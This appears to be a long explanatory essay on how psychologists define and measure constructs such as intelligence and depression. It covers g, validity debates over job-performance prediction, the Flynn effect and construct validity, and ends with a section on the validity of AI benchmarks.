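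An objection may be sound even when the objector is inconsistent. Alexander says that the Science Czar's complaints about the minimum-wage studies all make perfect sense, and the studies would have the same weaknesses if an unbiased person had pointed them out. The Czar's mistake was to accept the evidence from six restaurants. Similarly, someone who demands a definition of intelligence but never asks for a definition of crime may have accepted the crime rate too readily.

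## What did a century of intelligence testing achieve without an agreed definition?

Lawmakers define the offences counted in the crime rate, but nobody has the authority to define intelligence. When psychologists have asked one another for a definition, almost every one has given a different answer.

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading researchers, according to a reference article by EBSCO. Edward Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defined intellect as the power to respond well from the standpoint of truth or fact. Terman criticised the idea that intelligence is adaptability to new problems, because it doesn't show which kinds of adaptation matter. He looked instead to "the ability to distil meanings", noting that a person of very low ability may steer a car about as well as a genius. In his part of *Intelligence and Its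 Measurement* (1921), he also warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass a particular set of tests, which is close to what Boring proposed two years later.

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with 24 experts. According to Sternberg and Kaufman's *Human abilities*, the contributors of 1921 had stressed the ability to learn and to adapt to one's surroundings. Both themes recurred in 1986, and some contributors added the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers.

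The definitions differ in substance as well as wording. *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016) gives three answers. For Haier, intelligence is a set of mental abilities that includes a general ability to solve problems. For Sternberg, a smart person creates the best possible life within the constraints of the environment. Flynn would first ask which mental problems a society most wants people to solve, and then see who learns to solve them better or faster, given equal opportunity. A brilliant mathematician who has made a mess of his life is highly intelligent by Haier's definition but not very intelligent by Sternberg's.

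Thorndike thought such disagreements did little harm. He guessed that if people sorted human behaviour by whether it mainly involves intellect, character, skill or temperament, they would agree in about 90 percent of cases, but that they would seldom agree if they tried to make the division absolute. He observed that a great scholar may owe some of his achievement to eye muscles that help make reading a pastime.

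### What the experts agreed on

In 1984 Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman sent a questionnaire to 1,020 social scientists and educators, and 661 completed it. They reported the results in *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*. Respondents were divided on whether psychologists and educators agree about the kinds of behaviour that people call intelligent, with 53 percent saying they do and 39.5 percent saying they do not.

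A more direct question produced more agreement. Respondents ticked the elements of intelligence that they considered important from a list of 13, and then ticked those that the usual tests do not measure adequately. Some of the results were:

| Element | Important | Of those, not adequately measured |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | 99% | 20% |
| Problem-solving ability | 98% | 27% |
| Ability to gain knowledge | 96% | 42% |
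| Adapting to one's surroundings | 77% | 75% |
| Creativity | 60% | 88% |
| Motivation to achieve | 19% | 72% |

These figures probably overstate the agreement, because it is easier to tick "problem-solving ability" on a list than to agree on which problems count. People who make a career of testing may also be biased in favour of tests, which Snyderman and Rothman tried to guard against by including sociologists and cognitive scientists. They also warned that a survey cannot settle questions of fact. Even so, the answers are informative. Nearly all the experts put reasoning at the centre of intelligence, and most of those who counted creativity or adaptation as part of it thought the tests missed them.

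Ten years later the psychologist Linda Gottfredson tried to get experts to sign a common statement. The book *The Bell Curve*, by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, had set off a furious argument about IQ, class and race, and she thought the press was misinforming the public. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly. The signers thought they could measure intelligence well and describe what it does, but they acknowledged that researchers still understood little about the brain processes behind it.

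Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign the statement she had drafted. Of the 100 who replied in time, 52 signed. Among the 48 who declined, seven said that the statement did not represent the mainstream and eleven did not know whether it did. Others disliked its lack of caveats or the idea of a group statement in a newspaper, and some feared for their funding. Because Gottfredson chose whom to invite and gave them no chance to revise the draft, the signatures are weak evidence of a consensus on all 25 of its claims, which included very contentious ones about racial and ethnic groups. The replies are somewhat better evidence that a working definition was available, since only four of those who declined objected to the statement's concept of intelligence.

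*Controversy and consensus regarding the use of cognitive ability testing in organizations*, a later survey, found a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. In it, 703 members of a society of workplace psychologists responded to 49 propositions. They agreed that cognitive ability tests are valid and fair, and that the tests measure ability well but incompletely. They were most divided over whether cognitive ability has a unique status among the things an employer might test.

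Haier considers this enough to work with. He expects the definition of intelligence to change as research advances, just as the definitions of "atom" and "gene" did. That comparison holds only if the research has found something, and its main finding is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others.

### Extracting g

Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren's results in Classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart were positively correlated, so children who did well in one tended to do well in the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. It holds even for tests as different as defining words and rotating shapes in the head. Some psychologists have tried hard to avoid it. In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone designed tests to separate several independent "primary" abilities, but those abilities turned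 out to correlate with each other too.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two scores have no linear relation and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Suppose that a large group of people takes four tests, with these fictitious but realistic results:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
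| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman proposed that each score reflects a general factor, g, plus something specific to that test. If g is the only thing that two tests share, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, a loading being a test's own correlation with g. Writing V, A and P for the loadings of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern puzzles, this gives

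V × A = 0.56, V × P = 0.48, A × P = 0.42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives V² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so V is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for pattern puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory. There are six correlations but only four loadings, so the data could have contradicted the theory. The theory requires the correlation between pattern puzzles and digit memory to be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is the value in the table.

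The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance, or differences in people's scores, that g accounts for. For the four tests, the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent, an average of 43.5 percent. Another common method, principal components analysis, finds the weighted total of the four scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. For the same table, that total captures about 57 percent. The share is higher because the total also includes some of what is specific to each test. Haier's claim that g accounts for at least half the differences among people on intelligence tests therefore depends partly on the method and on which tests are in the set.

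Spearman's strict theory, in which only g connects the tests, is false. A vocabulary test and a reading test correlate more strongly than their loadings on g would predict, so psychologists add narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, below g. In Snyderman and Rothman's survey, 58 percent of respondents preferred a general factor with narrower ones beneath it, 13 percent preferred entirely separate abilities, and 16 percent thought that the data did not favour either.

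### What the scores predict

Thorndike wrote in 1921 that the value of a test score lies in "prophesying how well a person will do in other intellectual tasks." He expected a twelve-year-old's score to predict book-learning rather accurately, work with machines or crops less accurately, and dealings with people perhaps less accurately still. Much of what psychologists have since found supports him.

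Intelligence tests predict school results better than they predict other outcomes. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples, with more than 100,000 pupils, and estimated the correlation between intelligence scores and grades at 0.54, after correcting for measurement error and for samples that were less varied than the population. In an earlier study, Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children from tests at age 11 to national examinations at 16, and found a correlation of 0.81 between a general factor from the tests and a general factor from the examinations. Akbay objects that school exams and intelligence tests are much alike. That matters for deciding what the tests measure, but a school can still use the scores to predict which pupils will need help.

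Psychologists long cited a correlation of 0.51 between intelligence test scores and job performance, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The average correlation observed in the underlying studies was much lower. Schmidt and Hunter made two corrections to reach 0.51, and the dispute is mainly about one of them.

The first correction is for unreliable supervisor ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. With a typical reliability of 0.60, the standard formula raises an observed correlation of 0.24 to 0.24 / √0.60, or about 0.31.

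The second correction is for range restriction. Height would hardly predict success among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall, but it would predict very well who could play professionally. Likewise, if a firm has hired only high scorers, the correlation among its employees will be lower than it would be among all the applicants. The usual correction is

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

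where r is the correlation among employees and U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. Hunter estimated that employees' scores were only 0.67 times as spread out as those of the whole workforce, which makes U about 1.49 and raises 0.31 to about 0.44. (The published 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity.)

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that psychologists had been overcorrecting. They explained in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that about 80 percent of the studies tested people who already had the job and had almost never been hired on the basis of the test. The spread of scores in such a group should be only slightly smaller than among applicants. The 2022 analysis therefore dropped the second correction for ability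 tests, which left an estimate of 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, had the highest estimate, at 0.42.

Newer data give even lower estimates. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports an observed correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. As a baseline for interpreting these figures, if scores and performance both followed bell curves and the test were useless, half of the people who scored above average on it would also perform above average at work.

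| Correlation | Above-average scorers who perform above average |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 67% |
| 0.31 | 60% |
| 0.22 | 57% |

In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) replied that Sackett and colleagues had assumed, without checking, that range restriction was negligible. Most of the older studies used a test battery whose manual gives the spread of scores in every sample, and Hunter had calculated his figure from those spreads. Ones and Viswesvaran accepted that applicants for a particular job vary about 10 percent less than the workforce does. With that adjustment, the 0.31 in the example would become about 0.40.

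Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, question the supervisors' ratings. They reanalysed a group of older studies in which trained observers watched employees carry out set tasks from their jobs. Ability tests correlated 0.49 with performance on these tasks but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, without correction for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues reply that a soldier who repairs a radio under observation shows the best he can do, while an employer usually also cares about his work on an ordinary day, when effort matters more.

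The decline may also have a cause outside the tests. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) examined 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep fall, even before any correction. Steel and Fariborzi attribute it to the spread of higher education. If an employer considers only graduates, the applicants' scores vary less, so they predict performance less well. On this account, ability could matter as much at work as ever, even though the test became less useful for choosing between applicants. Several of Sackett's critics joined in a further defence of ability tests, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

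The old figure of 0.51 now looks too high for supervisors' ratings in most present-day jobs. Sackett and colleagues still call ability the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, though nobody has yet re-examined that estimate in light of their criticism. The two sides could have this dispute without defining intelligence, but they had to say what they meant by "job performance", because hands-on tests and supervisors' ratings gave such different answers.

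### One table, several explanations

A prediction can be accurate whatever its cause, but correlations alone are not enough to show that g is a single underlying ability that makes people good or bad at every kind of mental work.

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise without any general ability. He suggested that each test draws on a large sample of many small mental processes, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Imagine a mind with 100 such processes, all equally important and varying independently from person to person. Vocabulary uses 64 of them, arithmetic 49, pattern puzzles 36 and digit memory 25, each chosen at random. Vocabulary and arithmetic will then share about 64 × 49 / 100 = 31 processes, and the correlation between them is

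31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 0.56

This is the figure in the table above. The other five pairs also match the table, so a psychologist who tested these people would extract g with exactly the same loadings as before. Yet only about three of the hundred processes take part in all four tests, and those processes are no more important than the rest.

Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by the way children develop. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so gets better at reasoning, and better reasoning helps her to work out the meaning of new words. In a simplified version with two abilities, let K₁ and K₂ be the levels that each would reach alone, and let m be the strength of the help that each gives the other. The abilities settle at

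x₁ = K₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m x₁

Even if K₁ and K₂ are unrelated, the abilities x₁ and x₂ will be correlated. When K₁ and K₂ have equal variance, the correlation is 2m / (1 + m²), or 0.55 for m = 0.3. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) build on this approach in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, treating intelligence as a network of abilities.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) offer a third account, process overlap theory. It resembles Thomson's theory but gives a special role to the processes that control attention and hold information in mind. Many different tests need these processes, and a person who is weak in them can do badly on a test despite having the other skills it requires. This would explain why g is statistically almost the same as fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on skills already learned.

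Researchers have not settled on one of these theories. Correlations at a single time can't separate them, but other evidence might. Mutualism implies that strength in one mental ability should speed up improvement in another. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported that, among 785 people aged 14 to 25, those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning over about a year and a half, and that better reasoning likewise predicted larger gains in vocabulary. But people who train intensively on one mental task usually improve much less, if at all, on unrelated ones, which suggests that any such links are weak or slow.

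### Is g a statistic mistaken for a thing?

Gould made this charge in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He called the mistake reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a physical thing. He pointed out that his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the distance between galaxies had all increased over the same years. They would therefore correlate positively, and factor analysis would extract a strong general factor that corresponds to nothing in the world. He also argued that g is not the only way to describe the test results. Thurstone had shown that rotating the axes of the analysis, much like redrawing the grid on a map, can produce several separate abilities with no general factor.

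Gould was right that extracting a factor does not prove that a cause exists, as Thomson's hundred processes also show. His point about rotation is weaker, because rotating the axes leaves every correlation between the tests unchanged. Keeping the axes at right angles only seems to remove the general factor, because each test then loads on several abilities. If the axes are free to follow the clusters of tests, the abilities correlate and researchers can extract g from them.

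The link between the turtle and the cheese is also easier to dismiss than g. The two rose together over time, but comparing many turtles at one moment would show no such link. Mental tests do correlate across people of the same age. The choice of tests also has little effect on g. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave 436 adults three different sets of tests and found that the three g factors correlated almost perfectly. So g is not just an accident of one test battery, but a sampling theorist would expect the same result, because any large and varied battery draws on most of the same processes.

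Davis (1983), one of the book's fiercest critics, reported that nearly all reviewers in the general press praised it, while nearly all those in scientific journals were highly critical. Some of the scientific criticism was about history. The psychologist Franz Samelson, for instance, disputed Gould's claim that the army tests had led to American immigration restrictions, but mistakes of that kind don't affect the argument about g.

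Jensen avoided the argument about definitions in a different way, by replacing "intelligence" with g. Other researchers can check the claim that "vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on g", whereas "vocabulary is a good test of intelligence" invites an argument about words. The switch also removes one temptation to equivocate, because g has no everyday meaning.

Jensen still thought that g was a cause, so he had to answer Thomson. He pointed to links between g and things outside the tests, such as reaction times and brain size. These links are mostly modest, and a mind made of many overlapping processes could produce them too. Replacing the word "intelligence" with "g" also doesn't help a reader who wants to know about intelligence in the ordinary sense. Someone who concludes from a finding about g that one applicant is "brighter" than another has to show that g and ordinary brightness go together.

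In the exchange with Haier and colleagues, Flynn called Jensen's decision a mistake. He agreed that researchers need measurable concepts to make predictions, but thought they also need a broader concept of intelligence to put the tests in context. He said that Aboriginal Australians, for example, ranked the logical analysis taught in schools well below map reading, because a person who cannot find the way may die of thirst. A test of g could rank them accurately on school-type logic and miss what they most needed to learn. Making that criticism requires a concept of intelligence that includes more than g.

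### Intelligence as an index

Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test. Sternberg and Kaufman call this definition "empty and circular", and most textbooks agree. Han van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom defend it in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014). Their argument depends on distinguishing two ways a score can relate to its parts.

A fever causes a warm forehead, shivering and a high thermometer reading. These signs reflect the fever, so a doctor who leaves one out is still looking for the same illness. Psychologists call this a reflective model, and Jensen understood g this way. A stock-market index such as the Dow Jones fits what psychologists call a formative model. Statisticians calculate the index from the prices of selected shares, so it does not cause those prices, and a different selection of shares makes a different index.

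Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom argue that if mutualism is correct, an IQ score is an index, and there is no hidden quantity for the tests to detect. A search for the gene or brain area "for g" will then fail, just as a search for the location of health in the body would. Particular abilities such as working memory may still have identifiable causes in the brain. Choosing subtests becomes a practical matter, and the best test is the one that best predicts whatever people want to predict, such as success at school or work. Van der Maas and his colleagues suggest that an index of intelligence might even include the number of books a person owns.

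A consumer price index shows that this approach need not make a score arbitrary. Statisticians add up the prices of a basket of goods, weighted by how much households spend on each. No true price level exists apart from the basket, but people can still criticise an index by asking what it is for. A basket that left out rent would be a bad guide to the cost of living, and one that still included typewriter ribbons would be out of date.

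Strict operationism applies the same slogan to every concept, whatever anyone discovers. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom instead derive their definition from a theory of how abilities develop, and that theory could be wrong. If researchers found a single biological cause that affected performance on all the tests, IQ would measure something after all, and it would again make sense to ask how well a given test measured it.

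If IQ is an index, it doesn't explain why someone performs well. Saying "Ann learned to program quickly because her IQ is high" is then no better than saying that a company's shares rose because the Dow Jones did. The score can still predict that Ann will learn quickly, but the explanation has to come from her memory, her reasoning or what she already knew. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom accept this, and doubt that "measurement" is the right word for what an IQ test does.

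### Did the Dutch become more intelligent?

An index can also mislead when people compare distant dates. Economists face this problem when they compare prices across a century in which most of the goods changed, and it affects intelligence tests too. In the 1980s Flynn drew attention to a large rise in scores across many countries, now known as the Flynn effect. In one of his best-known cases, the average Dutch score on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a nonverbal test of abstract patterns, rose from 80 in 1952 to 100 in 1982, with both scores measured on the 1982 scale.

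Taken at face value, the average Dutch person of 1952 would have ranked in about the bottom tenth in 1982. If scores had the usual spread, about a quarter of the earlier group would have fallen below 70, a level that psychologists associate with intellectual disability. Nobody who remembered the Netherlands in 1952 would believe that. Genes cannot have changed much in thirty years, so the cause must be mainly how people lived. The usual suggestions include schooling, smaller families and better nutrition.

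Flynn's explanation is that the Dutch had changed their minds about which mental problems mattered. Psychologists had designed Raven's test to be fair to people of any culture, but he thinks it was more sensitive to culture than any other test, because it requires the kind of logic that schools teach. American results fit this explanation. Between 1947 and 2002, by his figures, children's scores rose about 24 points on a test that asks what two things have in common, but only about 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. The gains differed this much even though, within one generation, people who are good at one of these tests tend to be good at the others.

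Better measurement of the same kind would not show whether people had become more intelligent. The Dutch gained a great deal of intelligence if it is skill at abstract problems, but may have gained very little if it is the capacity to learn whatever one's society values, given equal opportunity. Psychologists have seriously defended both definitions. Researchers can check whether a test relates to ability in the same way in both generations, a condition called measurement invariance, but they have to say which ability they mean.

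A psychologist can still use the 1952 scores to compare Dutch people of 1952 with each other. A high scorer that year was probably a better prospect for an engineering course than a low scorer, even if both would have looked unpromising by 1982 standards.

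## When must a construct be defined more fully before its scores can be trusted?

The Dutch scores of 1952 were good enough for comparing people at the time, but not for deciding whether the Dutch later became more intelligent. How fully a construct must be defined therefore depends on what people want to conclude from its scores. Psychologists discuss this under the name construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the construct it is named after.

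### Defining a construct by degrees

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what psychologists should check before they publish a test. This was easy for some tests. An employer, for example, can compare scores on a typing test with how well people type. Anxiety tests have no such reliable standard. A psychiatrist's ratings may be no more accurate than the test, so if the two disagree, nobody can tell which is wrong.

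Two members of the committee, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), proposed a way around this in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They argued that scientists explain what a thing is by stating the laws that apply to it, and they called the whole set of laws a nomological network. Some laws connect one construct with another, as in "anxious people are more easily discouraged", and others connect a construct with something observable, such as sweating. The network must include some laws of the second kind, or no evidence could count against the theory.

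In their invented example, scores on a questionnaire correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If a psychologist only wants to predict sweating, there is nothing more to explain. If she says the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it may measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would sweat at the news too. She then finds that the scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career plans. Anxiety would explain this pattern much better than ambition.

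On this view, researchers define a construct gradually, as they discover more of its laws. Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists would know precisely what anxiety is only after discovering every law about it. A complete definition would have to come at the end of the research, as with implicit memory.

Their example about intelligence shows how the process might go. A psychologist with a rough idea of intellect tries out seven tests. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities all correlate with one another, but reaction time and two other laboratory measures don't correlate with anything. He concludes that intelligence is skill with words, and finds support for this when he learns that low scorers misread complicated directions and fall for bad arguments. But then performance on a coloured-block puzzle, explained entirely in mime, correlates strongly with the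 first four tests, so he has to revise his definition again.

Even one clause of a definition can help establish how much of a test's scores reflects the construct. Suppose psychologists agree only that creativity differs from knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of 0.40 is 0.16, so at least 16 percent of the consistent differences in scores reflect something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then by the same calculation at least 36 percent of the differences tentatively do reflect creativity. The share that reflects creativity is therefore between 36 and 84 percent.

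Cronbach and Meehl did ask that whoever proposes a test first state the network clearly enough for others to reject it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others and a colleague includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it does not. Neither is mistaken, and more data will not settle the disagreement until they say what they mean by the word.

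### When tests agree too much

Two measures can agree because they use the same method, even if they are supposed to measure different things. In 1920 Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices correlated at 0.63, which was implausibly high. Presumably raters who liked a teacher gave high marks for everything.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, found the same problem in experiments on rats. A 1937 study had measured both hunger and thirst in two ways, by how much a rat ran in an activity wheel and by its behaviour in an obstruction box, which works like Tolman's electrified grid. The two measures of hunger correlated 0.48. But hunger in the wheel correlated 0.87 with thirst in the wheel, about as closely as each wheel measure correlated with itself when repeated. The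 wheel scores were therefore hardly any use for telling hunger from thirst, and may mostly have reflected how lively the rat was.

Campbell and Fiske asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence is no agreement, or at least weaker agreement, with measures of something else. To get both, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits with at least two methods.

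Their best-known example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, meant to measure how well people understand others. In 1936 Edward Thorndike's son Robert compared it with an ordinary test of mental ability. The table shows how three social subtests correlated with each other and with three ordinary subtests.

| | Names and faces | Sense of humour | Recognising states of mind | Learning | Comprehension | Vocabulary |
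|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and faces | – | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Sense of humour | 0.30 | – | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Recognising states of mind | 0.23 | 0.31 | – | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The numbers in the first three columns are mostly smaller than those in the last three. The social subtests have an average correlation of 0.28 with each other and 0.36 with the ordinary subtests. If social intelligence were a separate ability and these subtests measured it, they would correlate more strongly with each other than with the ordinary subtests. The subtest on recognising states of mind has its highest correlation with vocabulary, perhaps because people have to know the words for states of mind to do well on it.

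Finding this out didn't require a definition of social intelligence, only agreement that it is supposed to differ from the ability to learn words and understand passages. The result counts heavily against this test, but another test, perhaps one that records how people behave around others, might still detect a separate social ability.

Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test a network of predictions, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

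### Does the attribute have to exist?

A network of correlations can look convincing even if there is nothing to measure. For example, everyone who answers yes to "Do you live in Paris?" also answers yes to "Do you live in France?" and "Do you live in Europe?", so the number of yeses puts people in a perfectly consistent order. But someone in Paris who scores 3 does not have more of some quality than someone in Spain who scores 1.

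Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter standard. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They thought psychologists had spent too much effort on how an attribute correlates with other attributes, and should study how it affects the answers to a test.

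For example, psychologists show children a balance with weights on both arms and ask which side will go down. Younger children usually count only the weights and ignore how far each is from the centre. Somewhat older children know that distance matters too, but guess when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. When the heavier side goes down in one of these problems, the younger children get it right and the older ones often get it wrong. A psychologist who understands how the children are reasoning can predict that this kind of problem will temporarily become harder as they get older, which can't be predicted from knowing only that test scores correlate with age.

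This standard lets people measure something before they can define it, but only if it exists and affects the scores. An early thermometer measured temperature, although nobody could yet say what temperature was, because temperature affected the mercury. No instrument could have measured caloric, even with an exact definition, because caloric does not exist. Whether an IQ test can be valid in this sense depends on the dispute about g. It can be if g is a common cause of performance on mental tests, but not if IQ is an index like the Dow Jones.

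Nobody can observe g directly, so researchers have to infer whether it exists from the kind of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl described. The two accounts of validity therefore fit together better than Borsboom and colleagues suggest. Cronbach and Meehl explain how one might find out that a test is valid in the sense that Borsboom and colleagues define.

### Which patient is more depressed?

In 2017 the psychologist Eiko Fried listed the symptoms covered by seven common depression scales. Each scale is a set of questions, and researchers treat the total score as the severity of a person's depression. Fried counted 52 different symptoms, including sadness, guilt, irritability and changes in weight. About 40 percent appeared in only one scale, and 12 percent appeared in all seven.

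Fried measured the overlap between each pair of scales by dividing the number of symptoms they share by the number that appear in either. If one scale covers 12 symptoms and another covers 15, and they share 7, the overlap is 7 / 20, or 0.35. The average overlap among the seven scales was about a third. *When All Else Fails, Listen to the Patient*, a paper on clinical trials, cites Fried's analysis in arguing that researchers need to agree on what to measure.

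The exact figure depends on which questions one counts as being about the same symptom. A later study, *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, used a GPT model to group the questions instead and found an average overlap of 0.574 for adult depression questionnaires. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* reports that total scores from different scales are often only moderately correlated, although scales with different symptoms could agree well if those symptoms usually occurred together. The scales also divide patients into mild, moderate and severe cases differently, so the choice of scale can affect who is admitted to a trial and who counts as recovered at the end.

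One patient might hardly sleep, lose weight and be unable to sit still, while another sleeps normally but feels worthless and sees no future. The clinician-rated Hamilton depression scale gives several points to sleep and other bodily symptoms, while the self-report Beck inventory concentrates more on patients' thoughts. The first patient may well score higher on Hamilton and the second on Beck. We can't say which patient is more depressed until someone specifies how much each kind of symptom should count.

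The official diagnosis has a similar problem. The American diagnostic manual requires five of nine symptoms for major depression, including either low mood or loss of interest. Two people can both meet this requirement and share only one symptom. *Mood Instability and Irritability as Core Symptoms of Major Depression* reports a statistical analysis in which the nine symptoms did not all measure the same attribute, and concludes that counting them is probably not justified.

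Someone first owes a fuller definition when reasonable indicators rank the cases differently. These two patients are like the person and the fishing rod, whose ranking depended on what "larger" meant. But a patient who cannot get out of bed, barely eats and thinks constantly of suicide would score high on any of the seven scales, so a doctor can call that patient severely depressed without choosing between them.

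For researchers who do not want to choose a definition but must use total scores, *Depression sum-scores don't add up* advises using several scales and trusting a conclusion only if it holds on all of them. This is easier than settling what depression is, but few do it. *Guided Internet-Delivered Treatment for Depression*, a review of 111 studies of online treatment, found 14 scales, and only 19 of the studies used a combination of scales as their main outcome.

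Economists now face the same choice more often, because AI models can turn newspapers or photographs into numbers cheaply. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution*, give the example of a researcher who wants to count articles about uncertainty over economic policy. She can use a model to draft many plausible sets of rules for what counts, and each may lead to a different conclusion. Dell and Rambachan point out that she cannot learn from the model which set answers her question.

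### What does a "reasoning" score measure?

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks have names like "reasoning" or "safety", so their scores raise the same question as a depression scale. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend separating four levels that social scientists distinguish when they measure contested ideas such as democracy. Here is how the levels might look for mathematical reasoning:

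| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that teachers, philosophers and psychologists mean by "mathematical reasoning" |
| Systematised concept | Solving school word problems by valid steps, as shown by correct answers and correct working |
| Instrument | 1,000 problems, an answer key, instructions for marking the working, and a formula for the total |
| Measurement | The score that one model gets |

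This separates two arguments that people easily confuse. Someone who says that school problems are too narrow to count as mathematical reasoning is criticising the systematised concept, while someone who says that the markers overlook mistakes in the working is criticising the instrument. A mathematics teacher could join the first argument without knowing how to run a benchmark. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

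The missing step can change a ranking. Suppose that model A gets 90 percent of the answers right but has valid working for only 60 percent of the problems, while model B gets 80 percent right and has valid working for 78 percent. A reasons better if only answers count, but B does if the working has to be valid. Both are sensible ways to mark a mathematics exam. Benchmark makers differ on such points too. Wallach and colleagues note that the widely used MATH test is about "problem-solving abilities", whereas the makers of FrontierMath had AI's possible contributions to mathematical research in mind.

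In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how common the problem is. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2 percent defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. So more than half of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. Only 53.4 percent of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 percent used estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests to compare models.

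These percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a definition is "contested" is also a matter of judgment. The reviewers judged that the claims in almost all of the papers stayed within the paper's own definition, which counts in the benchmarks' favour.

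Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite these results and conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Bean and colleagues recorded whether benchmark makers had argued for validity, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never explained why. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems, to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They ask for more clarity only when people treat it as a test of general logical reasoning. Benchmark makers can often avoid needing a fuller definition by making narrower claims.

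Other failures have little to do with definitions. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline-booking tasks in a benchmark. We don't need a theory of competence to see that this scoring is flawed.

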